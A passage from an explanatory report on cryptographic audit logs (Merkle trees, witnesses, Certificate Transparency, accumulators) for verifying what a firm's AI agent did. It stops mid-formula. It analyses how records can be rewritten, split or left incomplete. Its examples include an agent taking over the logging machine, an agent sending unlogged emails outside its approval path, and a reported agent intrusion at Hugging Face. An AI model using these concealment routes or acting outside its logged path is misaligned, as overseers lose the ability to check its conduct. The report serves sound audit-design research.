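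A single witness might be dishonest, so *tlog cosignature*, the companion specification for countersignatures, has users check for a quorum before they trust an inclusion proof. If each root needs signatures from N of the M witnesses, two conflicting roots need 2N signatures, so at least 2N − M witnesses have to sign both. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, at least one witness has to break the rules by signing both roots. A quorum of four raises that minimum to three, but the firm then can't get any root accepted if two witnesses are offline.

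With four witnesses and a quorum of two, the firm can get a quorum for two different roots even if every witness follows the rules. It sends one root to two witnesses and the other to the remaining two, and each witness countersigns the only version it has seen.

A log can also show auditors different trees when they choose their own witnesses. In a 2022 discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds logs for signatures, a contributor named Niels pointed out that if two parties trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, the log can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing. He also suggested that a witness stay anonymous until the log has committed to a root, so that the operator can't decide which version to show based on who is asking.

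Niels also distinguished between one countersignature and two. If a witness has signed two checkpoints of the same log, every entry covered by the smaller one is still present in the larger. But a single signature might be the witness's first for that log, so the firm could rewrite r5, sign up with a reputable witness the following week, and get a valid countersignature on root′. An auditor therefore needs to confirm that the witness first signed soon after the events in question.

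Another attack works even when all the witnesses are honest. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) considers a log that keeps one reader on an old checkpoint. Suppose the witnesses have signed checkpoints a to g. The log's operator shows the reader a, b and c, and then keeps returning c. Meanwhile, somebody else accepts a malicious entry covered by g. The reader doesn't find it in time, and nobody can prove misconduct by the log or the witnesses, because every checkpoint is genuine. Similarly, the firm could keep giving the regulator Monday's checkpoint and never show it one that covers Tuesday's email.

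Sigsum proposed timestamps as a remedy. Under *tlog cosignature*, a witness also signs the time and states that the root is the largest consistent one it has seen for the log. An auditor who receives an old signature can then ask for a newer one.

If enough witnesses collude with the firm, both auditors receive properly countersigned checkpoints and the split view survives. Comparing the two checkpoints exposes it, and the signatures are then evidence against the witnesses. If nobody compares roots or demands countersignatures, the firm can maintain both trees indefinitely. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that users can avoid trusting a log's operator only if somebody carries out every check, and that people often forget one because the log already seems verified.

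### Certificate Transparency

The largest test of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the right website. Hundreds of certification authorities can issue them, and a browser can't tell whether the website's owner asked for a given certificate. In July 2011 an intruder used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue a valid certificate for google.com. Nobody detected the resulting attacks on users in Iran until 28 August.

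Under Certificate Transparency, a certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs before issuing it. Organisations called monitors download the logs and look for certificates that a website's owner never requested. *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which this worked. On 14 September 2015 a Symantec subsidiary issued certificates for two Google subdomains without Google's request, and Google employees detected them by 17 September.

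When a log receives a certificate, it returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed period, known as the maximum merge delay, which is typically up to 24 hours. The authority usually puts this promise inside the certificate, and the browser checks the signature on it. A browser may therefore accept a certificate for up to a day before any monitor can find it. If the log's operator never adds the certificate, the promise and a later checkpoint prove misconduct, but only if somebody holding the promise goes back to check.

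Browsers mostly don't check whether logs keep their promises to include certificates. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, examined the major browsers' published policies and tested their behaviour. The browsers require promises from two different log operators but don't ask for inclusion proofs, partly because a request would tell the log's operator which website the user was visiting. They accept promises from only seven or eight operators. An attacker who controls any two of these can satisfy a browser, so users depend on all but one of them being honest, or at least not working together.

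Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists two production logs run by an organisation that also issues certificates. The requirement for a second operator prevents such an organisation from being the only one to vouch for itself.

### What the formal analyses prove

Dowling and colleagues defined four security properties and proved that Certificate Transparency has them. A dishonest log operator can't do any of the following:

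- present two different lists of entries for the same root
- present a list for a root, and also prove inclusion under that root of an entry that isn't in the list
- connect two roots with a valid consistency proof when the older list is not the beginning of the newer one

The fourth property prevents a dishonest monitor from framing an honest log operator for omitting an entry the operator promised to include. All four properties depend on collision resistance, and the fourth also requires unforgeable signatures.

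Crosby and Wallach proved similar results for the history tree, but they assumed that somebody had computed each root from a real list of entries. Dowling and colleagues dropped that assumption, since a dishonest operator can sign any 32 bytes. Their proofs therefore apply to a firm that makes its own roots. But each guarantee against the operator concerns either a single root or two roots linked by a proof, so the guarantees do not rule out a split view, in which the regulator and the insurer hold different roots with no proof linking them.

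The analysis also leaves out failures to act. Dowling and colleagues note that cryptography can't prevent an operator from omitting an entry it promised to include. They also leave open how quickly gossip would spread through the network and expose a dishonest log.

Treitz and Künnemann studied who can be held responsible when a browser accepts a false certificate. The protocol should identify everyone who caused this and blame nobody else, a property they call accountability. They modelled the certification authorities, logs, monitors and browsers in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exists within the model. The model treats the cryptography as perfect.

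Ordinary Certificate Transparency provides accountability only if both the monitor and the logs are honest. The Tamarin prover found an attack that works when the logs can be dishonest. A corrupt authority issues a false certificate, and a corrupt log promises to include it but hides the entry from the monitor. The browser accepts the certificate while the monitor finds nothing wrong, so nobody is blamed.

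Chrome partly solves this problem by letting users opt in to sending Google a random selection of the certificates and promises they encounter, which a Google monitor then checks against the logs. Treitz and Künnemann proved that this removes the need to trust the logs, because the monitor now has the certificate. Users must still trust Google's monitor, and they reveal part of their browsing history to Google. The guarantee covers only the certificates that the monitor audits. If clients audit each certificate with probability p, an attacker who sends them n false certificates is detected with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 per cent, that probability is 1 per cent for one certificate and 63 per cent for a hundred.

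Gossip did less well. Browsers never adopted it, because they have no standard way to contact one another, and home routers and firewalls interfere with direct connections. A monitor that receives a root from a browser can ask the log for a consistency proof and identify the log as dishonest when the proof fails. But it can't tell from the root alone whether the hidden certificate was false or whether an authority did anything wrong. Similarly, the regulator and the insurer could compare roots to prove that the firm keeps two versions of its record, but they couldn't learn from the roots that the difference is an email address.

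These results carry over to a private record. In Certificate Transparency, the attack requires an authority and a log to work together, but the firm can mount it alone because it both writes the entries and runs the log. A private record also has no equivalent of the website owner, who can recognise a false entry.

### Witness networks in 2026

Witnesses would remove much of the need for gossip, but few are ready for auditors to rely on. The IETF draft *Collectively Witnessing Log Servers in CT*, which has expired, proposed adding witness signatures to Certificate Transparency so that browsers could detect a split view even if an attacker controlled their network connection.

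Development has moved to general-purpose witnesses that can follow any kind of log. The Witness Network project publishes shared lists of logs, and Sigsum has updated its software so that a witness can fetch a list automatically. The witnesses are mostly for testing. In the spring of 2026 Google listed one for development and one for staging (final testing before full service), but was still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* described a similar situation in June. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its service has "decent odds of encountering bugs".

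A witness that loses its stored checkpoints can't check whether a new root conflicts with an old one, and might sign a rewritten record as if the log were new. Google says it may reset its development witness at any time without notice. Mih asks witnesses to keep every checkpoint they have received from a log, rather than only the latest.

Independent witnesses are also scarce. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines built to act as witnesses, but a single team at Google, TrustFabric, is responsible for the network. The post counts the team as one "reputational unit" and calls for more such units. A quorum of eight of the 15 devices would give an auditor little protection against a fault in the software they share. When Sigstore released the new version of its log, whose configuration dates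 from October 2025, it still described witnessing as something it would add "soon".

Witnesses never see the entries. They check only that each new version of the tree extends the last, so a firm with a private record can use a witness without disclosing anything its agent did. But an auditor can't ask a witness whether r5 exists or what it contains, so the firm still has to open the entry.

### Entries written after a compromise

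So far the dishonest party has been the firm, but it could also be an intruder, or the agent itself if it gains control of the machine that keeps the record. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey studied this problem in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998).

In their design, the logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. The logging software uses the current key to compute an authentication code for each entry. It then replaces the key with a hash of itself and erases the old one. Leaving out some details, the keys run as follows:

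```
A0 = starting key      (seals r0)
A1 = H(A0)             (seals r1)
A2 = H(A1)             (seals r2)
...
A5 = H(A4)             (seals r5)
```

An agent that takes over the machine after r4 finds A5 there. It can calculate A6 and every later key, but it can't run the hash backwards to recover A4. If it alters any of the first five entries, it can't produce the matching code, so the trusted machine will detect the change when it recomputes the keys from A0. Cryptographers call this forward integrity.

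The protection ends at the takeover. The agent has A5, so it can write anything in r5 and seal it correctly. Schneier and Kelsey state that no cryptographic method can make the machine record events truthfully once an attacker controls it.

Witnesses have the same limit. Mih observes that a thief with the firm's signing key can't replace history that the witnesses already hold, but can sign false checkpoints from then on. Entries added since the last countersignature are no safer than entries in a log without witnesses, and the draft forbids firms from claiming otherwise.

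Sealing does much less to protect an auditor from the firm. The firm runs the logging machine, so it can copy each key before the software erases it, then alter and reseal any entry later. An auditor who received a root before the change could use it to detect the change, but not to detect an entry that was false from the start.

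## Which concealment can no query to the root reveal?

Suppose the firm anchors its roots by sending checkpoints to several independent witnesses every few minutes. The regulator and the insurer hold the same checkpoints, and nobody is keeping a second version of the tree. Nobody can rewrite an entry after the witnesses have signed.

The auditor can ask for openings, consistency proofs, proofs of absence, ranges, totals, or a zero-knowledge proof that every entry obeys a rule, but the answers depend only on the committed entries. If two different courses of events at the firm would have produced identical entries, they would also have produced identical answers, so no query can distinguish them.

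### Five kinds of concealment

The simplest way to hide an event is never to record it. If the firm leaves r5 out, no query can expose the omission, because the hashes cover only what the firm put in.

The omission may also be accidental. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a system that records an agent's tool calls, arranges the records in Merkle trees and places the roots on a blockchain. They state that completeness is not one of its goals. An action that bypasses the recording software leaves no entry, and an auditor can't tell from the log alone whether somebody suppressed an event before its batch was complete.

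The firm can also write a false entry, such as an r5 with an inside address, and a query will return it as written. The auditor might catch a careless lie by opening a second entry that contradicts it, such as a manager's approval that names the outside address. If the firm keeps its entries consistent, the auditor needs evidence from outside the committed entries.

*AuditWeave* (2026), a design for evidence trails in AI-assisted work, assumes that the software records events honestly. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) distinguishes whether the record of a decision has the required parts, which software can check, from whether it is true, which no check on the record can settle. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability, in which some described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing and content.

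The firm can also keep the events in a different log. For example, it might run two copies of the agent, each with its own log, and tell the auditor about only one. This is not a split view, because the firm isn't presenting two versions of the same log. Both logs pass every consistency check, and an honest witness would countersign the checkpoints of each. A query to the first root could lead to the second log only if an entry mentioned it, for instance because one agent had handed a task to the other. Wu and Zhang (2026) similarly note in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* that a full set of records for one attempt at a task doesn't show that there were no other attempts.

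Destroying an entry's content after committing to it is easier to notice. If the firm has deleted the text of r5 but kept the hashes, it can still prove that h5 sits at position 5, but it can't produce an entry that hashes to h5, so a query exposes the loss. The entry's content stays hidden unless the firm added no salt and the auditor can guess the exact text.

Bindschaedler and colleagues store the content separately from the hashes, and warn that if the firm loses this store and has no other copy, the root proves only that a log existed. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising what agents do, deliberately clears the encrypted details of old entries after a set period and adds an entry recording the deletion. The hash chain still verifies, so routine deletion and a cover-up can look the same to an auditor who has only the hashes.

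Finally, no query can retrieve facts the firm never collected. When a manager approves the email to the supplier, the entry records their name, the time and perhaps the text on their screen. It can't show whether they read the attachment or understood what they were approving. Sometimes the designers leave a field out deliberately. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action a model proposed but not its reasoning, partly because reasoning traces raise privacy concerns and model providers may forbid logging them. The firm could add some of the missing fields to future entries.

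An entry that nobody happens to open is not concealed in this sense, because a query to its position would reveal it.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a formal account of what an auditor can conclude from such records. It starts with the claim itself. A claim is auditable when somebody has specified four things before the check begins:

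- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records required, who writes them, and that the auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The auditor can tell without reading anything that the claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test. A claim that could pass is "Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of our email policy."

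A claim that every action in scope met a policy has three possible verdicts. It is contradicted if the required records establish that at least one such action broke the policy. It is supported if each recorded action complied and there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope. Otherwise, it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The third verdict comes from *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework that judged actions one at a time. In that framework, a missing required field could make an action undecidable, no matter how many other events the log contained. Zhao extends this to claims about many actions, where a missing entry matters as much as a missing field.

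### Two histories with the same records

Suppose the firm claims that every outside email had a grant, meaning a permission that covered it. The auditor reads only the firm's own record. Here are two histories that fit what the auditor can see:

```
                       history 1     history 2
emails sent            a, b          a, b, c
emails with a grant    a, b          a, b
emails in the record   a, b          a, b
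anchored root          R             R
claim                  true          false
```

In the second history the agent sent a third email without a grant, and the firm left it out.

Zhao calls a rule for reaching verdicts sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The central lemma is that if a sound rule reads the same records in two histories, and the claim is true in only one of them, the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

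The rule reads the same records in both histories, so it returns the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, which leaves only "undecidable".

The proof does not depend on how the rule works. Even a rule that opened every entry and recomputed every hash would still be reading the same records, however long it ran.

The coverage corollary applies the lemma to an audit. If, whatever happened, the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any independent record that the rule reads, then a sound rule never returns "supported". When the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. When the claim is true, adding one violation that the firm doesn't record would make it false but leave the firm's record and the independent records unchanged. By the lemma, the verdict must then be "undecidable". An auditor who reads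 only the firm's own records is always in this position.

Another corollary separates integrity from completeness. Under the same condition, signatures, hash chains and independently held checkpoints of the firm's entries can't justify "supported" either. An action that the firm leaves out changes neither the entries it signed nor a checkpoint computed from those entries, so everything verifies in both histories. This holds for a Merkle root however well the firm anchors it. (Hearsay, an experiment that Zhao cites, found the same weakness in a hash-chained log that an agent's software kept about itself.)

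A similar argument covers approvals. A policy may require a person to approve each email's recipient and attachment. If the independent records don't show such an approval for some email, there is a twin history in which nobody gave it, and the firm's own log may contain an approval in both histories. An independent log that shows somebody approved "an email" but leaves out the address is therefore not enough.

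Earlier research on distributed systems met much the same limit. *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, considers networks of computers under different owners. Instead of trying to prove every misdeed, it covers only misbehaviour that affects a correct computer, either through a message it receives or through an expected message that never arrives. Messages between two dishonest computers can go unobserved. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a fault detection system that therefore guarantees to catch only faults whose effects a correct computer observes. *TNIC* (2025), which builds a version of this protocol on special network hardware, keeps the same restriction. An email to an honest supplier would leave a trace outside the firm, but an agent reading a payroll file might affect no outsider.

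### One exception can refute a claim

Such a claim is easier to refute than to support. Suppose the policy requires a grant for every outside email. The records show that the agent sent one, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it. Zhao proves that "contradicted" is then correct in every history that fits those records, whatever else the firm left out. The email must have happened because, under the model's assumptions, independent writers are accurate and the firm doesn't invent actions. Any grant for it would have appeared in the complete log.

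The log of grants has to be complete because the violation is the absence of a grant. If the policy banned all emails to a competitor, one authenticated email to that competitor would prove a violation. An anchored root helps here because the firm can't withdraw or rewrite an incriminating entry after committing to it. The firm can refuse to open the entry, but the auditor will see the refusal.

Showing that something is missing takes care. Wu and Zhang distinguish three findings that auditors could easily confuse:

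- The auditor's search didn't return the record, which may mean only that the search was too narrow.
- The record is nowhere in the material available to the auditor, which requires a reason to think that the search covered all of it.
- The record never arrived by its deadline, which requires a history of what arrived and when, because somebody may have received it on time and deleted it later.

Supporting the claim requires evidence about emails that nobody has mentioned. The auditor needs independent records that would have shown any violation, and Zhao notes that even these are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a mail gateway's log supports the claim only if the agent could not send email without going through the gateway.

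### How much depends on the assumptions?

Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never records one that didn't happen. This is generous to the firm, which might well invent a virus scan that its policy required and its agent skipped. Taken strictly, the assumption even excludes the false address in r5, because the agent never sent an email to that internal address.

The results against "supported" still hold if the firm can invent records. The lemma applies to any two histories with the same records, whether they match because the firm left something out or because it made something up. Allowing inventions only adds histories that the auditor can't rule out.

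Refutation does depend on the assumption when the firm's own log is the only evidence of an action. A firm has little reason to invent a violation, but a software fault might log an email that was never sent, and an intruder might plant an entry to embarrass the firm. A third party's delivery record would settle whether the email was sent.

The assumption that independent writers are accurate is harder to accept. If the gateway fails to log an email, the auditor may call a false claim supported. If the authorization server loses a grant it issued, the auditor may call a true claim contradicted. The model also treats an approval under somebody's account as that person's own, which may be wrong if a colleague has the password.

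In the model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it, so a gateway run by another team in the same firm counts as independent. That may be good enough for an internal audit. But a regulator who suspects the firm's management would have to treat the gateway's log as another of the firm's own records, and the coverage corollary would then rule out "supported" again.

### One claim in five evidence states

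Zhao applies the verdicts to an example about emails. Its records were constructed for teaching, and nobody ran an agent to produce them.

A firm has an agent that summarises documents and emails them. The firm says, "a person approves every external email". The policy behind this statement, P-7, covers emails with attachments. A signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends such an email, and the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient.

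The claim to check is that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the firm's claim, because it leaves out emails without attachments and counts approval in batches. The records come from the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but not what it sent in March, so the auditor cannot decide the claim.

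State B adds the records for one email, tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant, and the authorization server recorded a user approving that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with a matching hash. This email met the policy, but verifying the claim still requires a match for every other delivery in March.

State C concerns tx-23, an email sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window but names no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the authorization server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant that covers it, so the March claim is contradicted. The verdict shows only that the approval P-7 requires didn't exist; the user may still have meant to send the email.

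In State D, the agent's log for tx-31 records no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be wrong, and the verdict for this email is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. If the server had anchored checkpoints on either side of the missing hour, the auditor could tell how many entries the firm had lost, but not whether one of them covered tx-31.

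State E most closely resembles the problem with the root. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes verification, and lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email has no matching grant, but nobody has established that the agent sent it, so its verdict is undecidable. No outside party holds a checkpoint of the log, so the firm could also have rewritten the chain. An anchored root would rule out a later rewrite but leave the other explanations open.

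States C and E together give a firm that cares only about the verdict an incentive to leave the fourth email out of the agent's log, unless the auditor or the law counts an unexplained gap against it. The log included tx-23, and that entry helped to contradict the claim, while the missing email leads only to "undecidable". Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information, but leaves this as a question for discussion.

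Zhao has not tested the method. The proposed test would start from complete records with known violations, delete fields or whole records, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Do sequence numbers solve the problem?

One way to expose deletions is to number every action. If the entries run from 0 to 7 and the firm removes number 5, the auditor sees 4 followed by 6. The firm could renumber the later entries, but the new root would not match the one the witnesses already hold.

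Numbering the entries exposes removals as gaps in the sequence, which the checking software in *aiAuthZ* reports separately from other faults. Removing the last entry leaves no gap, so the end of the log needs extra protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and a hash chain alone detected all but the deletion of the final entry. Adding Merkle trees over batches of entries caught that deletion too, as would an anchored count.

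An event that never received a number leaves nothing to detect:

```
removed after numbering:   0  1  2  3  4  _  6  7
never numbered:            0  1  2  3  4  5  6
```

In the second row the firm sent the outside email without logging it, and the next action took number 5, so the sequence has no gap. Signed message streams have the same limit. Wu and Zhang point out that RFC 5848, a standard for signing system log messages, can help detect a missing message but doesn't specify which events must generate a message.

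Numbers are more useful if something outside the agent's control assigns them. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording at five points that an agent would normally have to pass: calls to the model, tool calls, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and delegated tasks. A separate recorder at each point numbers everything that passes through, so if somebody later drops an entry, the next entry's number exposes the gap. But an effect that travels through another channel "leaves no discontinuity to expose", and a recorder that colludes with the firm can also omit entries. The paper concludes that only a conflict with records that someone else controls can reveal collusion.

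They also ask the firm to publish, before the system runs, a signed list of the channels it records and the channels it knows it doesn't record. An investigator can then tell whether evidence has gone missing or the firm never arranged to collect it. The list is still the firm's own statement, so it won't include channels the firm leaves out or doesn't know about.

Another approach is to fix in advance which records each kind of event must produce. Under Wu and Zhang's scheme, if the agent calls an outside service, a record of the result is due by a deadline. If the deadline passes and the auditor can show that no such record arrived, the account is incomplete. No result is due if the firm's controls refused the call. The scheme catches a missing result when the auditor knows about the call, but if the firm never records the call, the auditor may not know that any result was due. Wu and Zhang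 therefore don't let an auditor infer from a missing result that there was no call. If the auditor has neither proof of a gap nor other grounds for thinking that the list of calls is complete, the verdict is "unknown".

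## How much must be disclosed as the record grows?

To prove that r5 was in the eight-entry record, the firm sent three hashes. Real agents produce much longer records. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from about 17,600 logged actions over five days. Suppose the firm's record is that long and its witnesses hold the root.

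To open an entry, the firm sends the hashes in the inclusion proof and discloses the entry's content, which somebody then has to read. The proof hardly grows as the record does. The amount of content disclosed and read depends on how many entries the auditor opens, which can be a few hundred or nearly all of them.

### The size of one proof

An inclusion proof contains one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long. Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a tree over n entries has log2(n) levels below the root, rounded up, and a proof takes about 32 × log2(n) bytes.

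| Entries in the record | Hashes in the proof | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 |
| 17,600 | 15 | 480 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 960 |

Some entries need fewer hashes when the count isn't a power of two. In the record of 17,600 entries, the first 16,384 need 15 hashes each and the rest need 9 to 12. Consistency proofs grow at the same rate.

Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving one random event in a hash chain of 80 million events might take 800 MB, compared with 3 KB for their tree.

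No such formula gives the size of an entry's content. The log lines in Crosby and Wallach's test averaged about 175 bytes, so each proof was much longer than the line it proved. An agent's tool call might return a 2 MB file, about 4,000 times the size of a 480-byte proof. The firm can keep such an entry short by recording the file's hash instead of the file itself, and supplying the file only if the auditor asks for it.

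### Measured sizes and speeds

In 2009, Crosby and Wallach published measurements of their prototype running on a 2007 desktop machine. The prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, spending 83 per cent of its time on digital signatures. It produced 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for recent events, which were already in memory, but only 32 per second for events anywhere in the log, because it had to read from disk.

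The proofs averaged 2,400 bytes for recent events and 3,100 bytes for events anywhere in the log, much more than the formula predicts. A proof from a log of 80 million events needs 27 hashes, which take up 540 bytes because the prototype used an older hash function with 20-byte hashes. Each node also carried 20 bytes of attributes for searching, which doubles the total to 1,080 bytes. The rest is presumably the event itself and the file format. Ordinary compression halved the proofs, and since hashes don't compress, a large part of each proof must have been other data.

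*MHOT* (2026) describes a newer tree for storing blockchain accounts. In its tests, proofs from the tree that the Ethereum blockchain now uses were 2,304 to 2,867 bytes long for between 100,000 and 1.6 million keys, about twice as long as MHOT's.

| | Crosby and Wallach, 2009 | *MHOT*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 80 million log events | Up to 1.6 million keys |
| One proof | 2,400 to 3,100 bytes | Roughly 1,150 to 1,430 bytes |
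| Time to make a proof | About 0.1 ms from memory, 31 ms from disk | From 0.012 ms |
| Time to check a proof | About 0.1 ms, after slow parsing | From 0.0055 ms |

The columns show how efficient these proofs have become, but they can't be used to rank the two designs, because one is a log in time order and the other looks up keys. *SoK* (Malvai, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 30 designs for proving what is stored under a key, and calls a fair experimental comparison "currently infeasible". Many of the older designs have no working code, and the newer ones assume different threats.

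Ethereum's proofs are long partly because its tree is wide. Each node can have 16 children, so a million entries need only five levels, but a proof may have to include 15 neighbouring hashes at each level. That comes to 75 hashes, or 2,400 bytes, compared with 640 bytes for a tree with two children per node. MHOT allows up to 32 children per node but arranges them in a small Merkle tree, so a proof needs about five hashes per node instead of 31.

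### Opening several entries together

If the auditor asks for both r4 and r5, the firm sends those entries and only two hashes, h67 and h0123, because the auditor can compute h4 and h5 from the entries and combine them into h45. Two separate proofs would have taken six hashes.

In general, the firm sends one hash for each of the largest subtrees that contain no opened entry:

```
opened          hashes needed              number
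r5              h4, h67, h0123             3
r4, r5          h67, h0123                 2
r1, r5          h0, h23, h4, h67           4
r0 to r3        h4567                      1
r0 to r7        none                       0
```

For a given number of entries, the proof is smallest when they are neighbours and largest when they are scattered. Crosby and Wallach give an upper limit on proof size that grows with (1 + t) × log2(n) for t matching events in a log of n events, and found the least overhead when the matches were next to each other. An agent usually works on a task in consecutive steps, so an auditor following one task from start to finish gets a short proof.

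The hash of a full subtree never changes, so an auditor who comes back every month can keep the hashes from earlier audits and have the firm leave them out of new proofs, as Crosby and Wallach suggested in the talk on their paper. If the auditor already has h0123 from a consistency proof, opening r5 takes two hashes instead of three.

The entries themselves still have to be sent and read. *vCause* (2026) describes a system for auditing the logs of cloud computers. In its tests on a tree with 25 million nodes, the time to check every event in a given period grew with the number of events returned.

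### Proofs of constant size

Some commitments have proofs that don't grow with the record at all. The oldest kind is the RSA accumulator, which uses arithmetic with very large numbers in place of a tree. The firm converts each entry into a prime number, p0 for r0 and so on, and multiplies the primes together in the exponent of a fixed number g:

```
commitment:      A  = g^(p0 × p1 × ... × p7) mod N
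proof for r5:    w5 = g^(p0 × ... × p4 × p6 × p7) mod N
auditor checks:  w5^p5 mod N = A
```

The proof leaves out p5, and the auditor puts it back. N is the product of two large secret primes and is commonly 2,048 bits long. At that length, the proof takes 256 bytes, the same as eight hashes, however many entries the record has. It is shorter than a Merkle proof in any record of more than 256 entries.

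Anyone who knows the two factors of N can produce a valid proof for an entry that was never included, so the firm must not choose N. The auditor could choose it, but later auditors would then have to trust the first one. *Distributed Security* (2026) notes that several parties can generate N jointly to reduce this problem.

An accumulator also commits to a set, not an ordered list. The firm could put the position inside each entry, but it could still include both "5: email to an outside address" and "5: email to an inside address" and open whichever suited it.

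Polynomial commitments do fix positions. The firm turns each entry into a number and finds a polynomial f that passes through them all, so that f(5) is the number for r5. The commitment is the value of f at a secret point s, which the setup has hidden inside a point on an elliptic curve so that nobody can read it. To show that f(5) = y, the firm uses a fact from school algebra: f(X) − y can be divided by X − 5 without a remainder only if f(5) really is y. It computes the quotient q and sends q(s), hidden in the same way. The auditor then uses an operation called a pairing to check that

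```
f(s) − y = q(s) × (s − 5)
```

without learning s. On one widely used curve, BLS12-381, the proof is a single point and takes 48 bytes. Here too somebody has to generate a secret and destroy it, since anyone who knows s can forge proofs. The setup must also publish a list of values as long as the largest record it will support.

| | Merkle tree | RSA accumulator | Polynomial commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
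| Proof for one in a million entries | 640 bytes | 256 bytes | 48 bytes |
| Setup | None | A number whose factors nobody knows | A secret that somebody must destroy, and a long public list |
| Making a proof | Look up stored hashes | Work that grows with the record, if done from scratch | Divide a polynomial as long as the record, unless prepared in advance |
| Checking a proof | About 21 hashes | One exponentiation | Pairings |
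| Fixes positions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Against a quantum computer | Probably safe | Broken | Broken |

The last row matters for records that firms must keep for many years. Someone with a large quantum computer could factor N or recover s, and could then open an old commitment to any value. Nobody knows of a comparable attack on SHA-256.

The small proofs also take longer to make and check. *Asynchronous BFT Asset Transfer* (2024) measured 9 milliseconds to convert one element into a suitable prime. At that rate, the firm would need two and a half hours to convert a million entries before it could start on the commitment. Kemmoe and Lysyanskaya (2024) judged that this conversion had made earlier RSA accumulators too slow for practical use, and designed one that avoids it.

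Designs based on pairings don't need primes. *Privacy-Aware Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms (SNPs) using Bilinear Group Accumulators in Batch Mode* (2024) reported that a pairing-based accumulator holding genetic data took 0.86 milliseconds to make a proof and 10.9 milliseconds to check it. *FlexProofs* (2026), a scheme that ties each entry to a position, took 0.82 seconds to commit to 65,536 entries and 6 milliseconds to check a proof. MHOT's tests showed the same gap as the older work, with hash-based proofs taking microseconds and polynomial commitments taking milliseconds.

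According to Decentralized Thoughts' *Bilinear accumulators for cryptocurrency* (2020), pairing-based accumulators can't be updated efficiently, which makes them awkward to use for a record that gains entries every minute. Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and Papadopoulos built a public log on accumulators to save bandwidth, but reported slower additions and high memory use, both of which would have to improve before anyone could deploy it.

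*Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (Christ, Korten and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether a better design could get constant-size proofs from ordinary hashing. It proves a limit on a closely related quantity, the number of hashes the auditor must compute. If the hash function is ideal, meaning its outputs are completely random, and the auditor's check involves no chance, that number must grow with the logarithm of the record's length. A Merkle tree with wide nodes already achieves the best possible rate. If a scheme could do much better, someone could use it to send a long random message in fewer bits than the message contains, which is impossible.

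Christ and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which checking a Merkle proof for a record of 1,024 entries was 400 times faster than checking a constant-size proof based on pairings. The Merkle proof takes about ten hashes to check, which together take less time than one pairing, even though the number of hashes grows with the record while the number of pairings stays fixed.

*Towards Stateless Clients in Ethereum* (2025) tested a compromise called a Verkle tree, a wide tree with a polynomial commitment at each node, so proofs don't have to list every neighbour. The proofs still grew with the logarithm of the number of keys. One test machine ran out of memory beyond about 17 million keys and the other beyond about 34 million.

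For the firm's record of 17,600 entries, an RSA proof would save 224 bytes per opening. That saving is useful on a blockchain, where thousands of computers receive every proof, but it makes little difference to an audit in which each entry may be thousands of bytes long and a person has to read it. A single RSA or polynomial proof can also cover many openings at once, but the entries still make up most of what the firm sends.

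### How many entries must the auditor open?

Suppose that b of the n entries break a rule and the auditor opens k entries at random. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k entries from n, and C(n − b, k) of them avoid every bad one. The chance of missing all the bad entries is therefore

```
C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)
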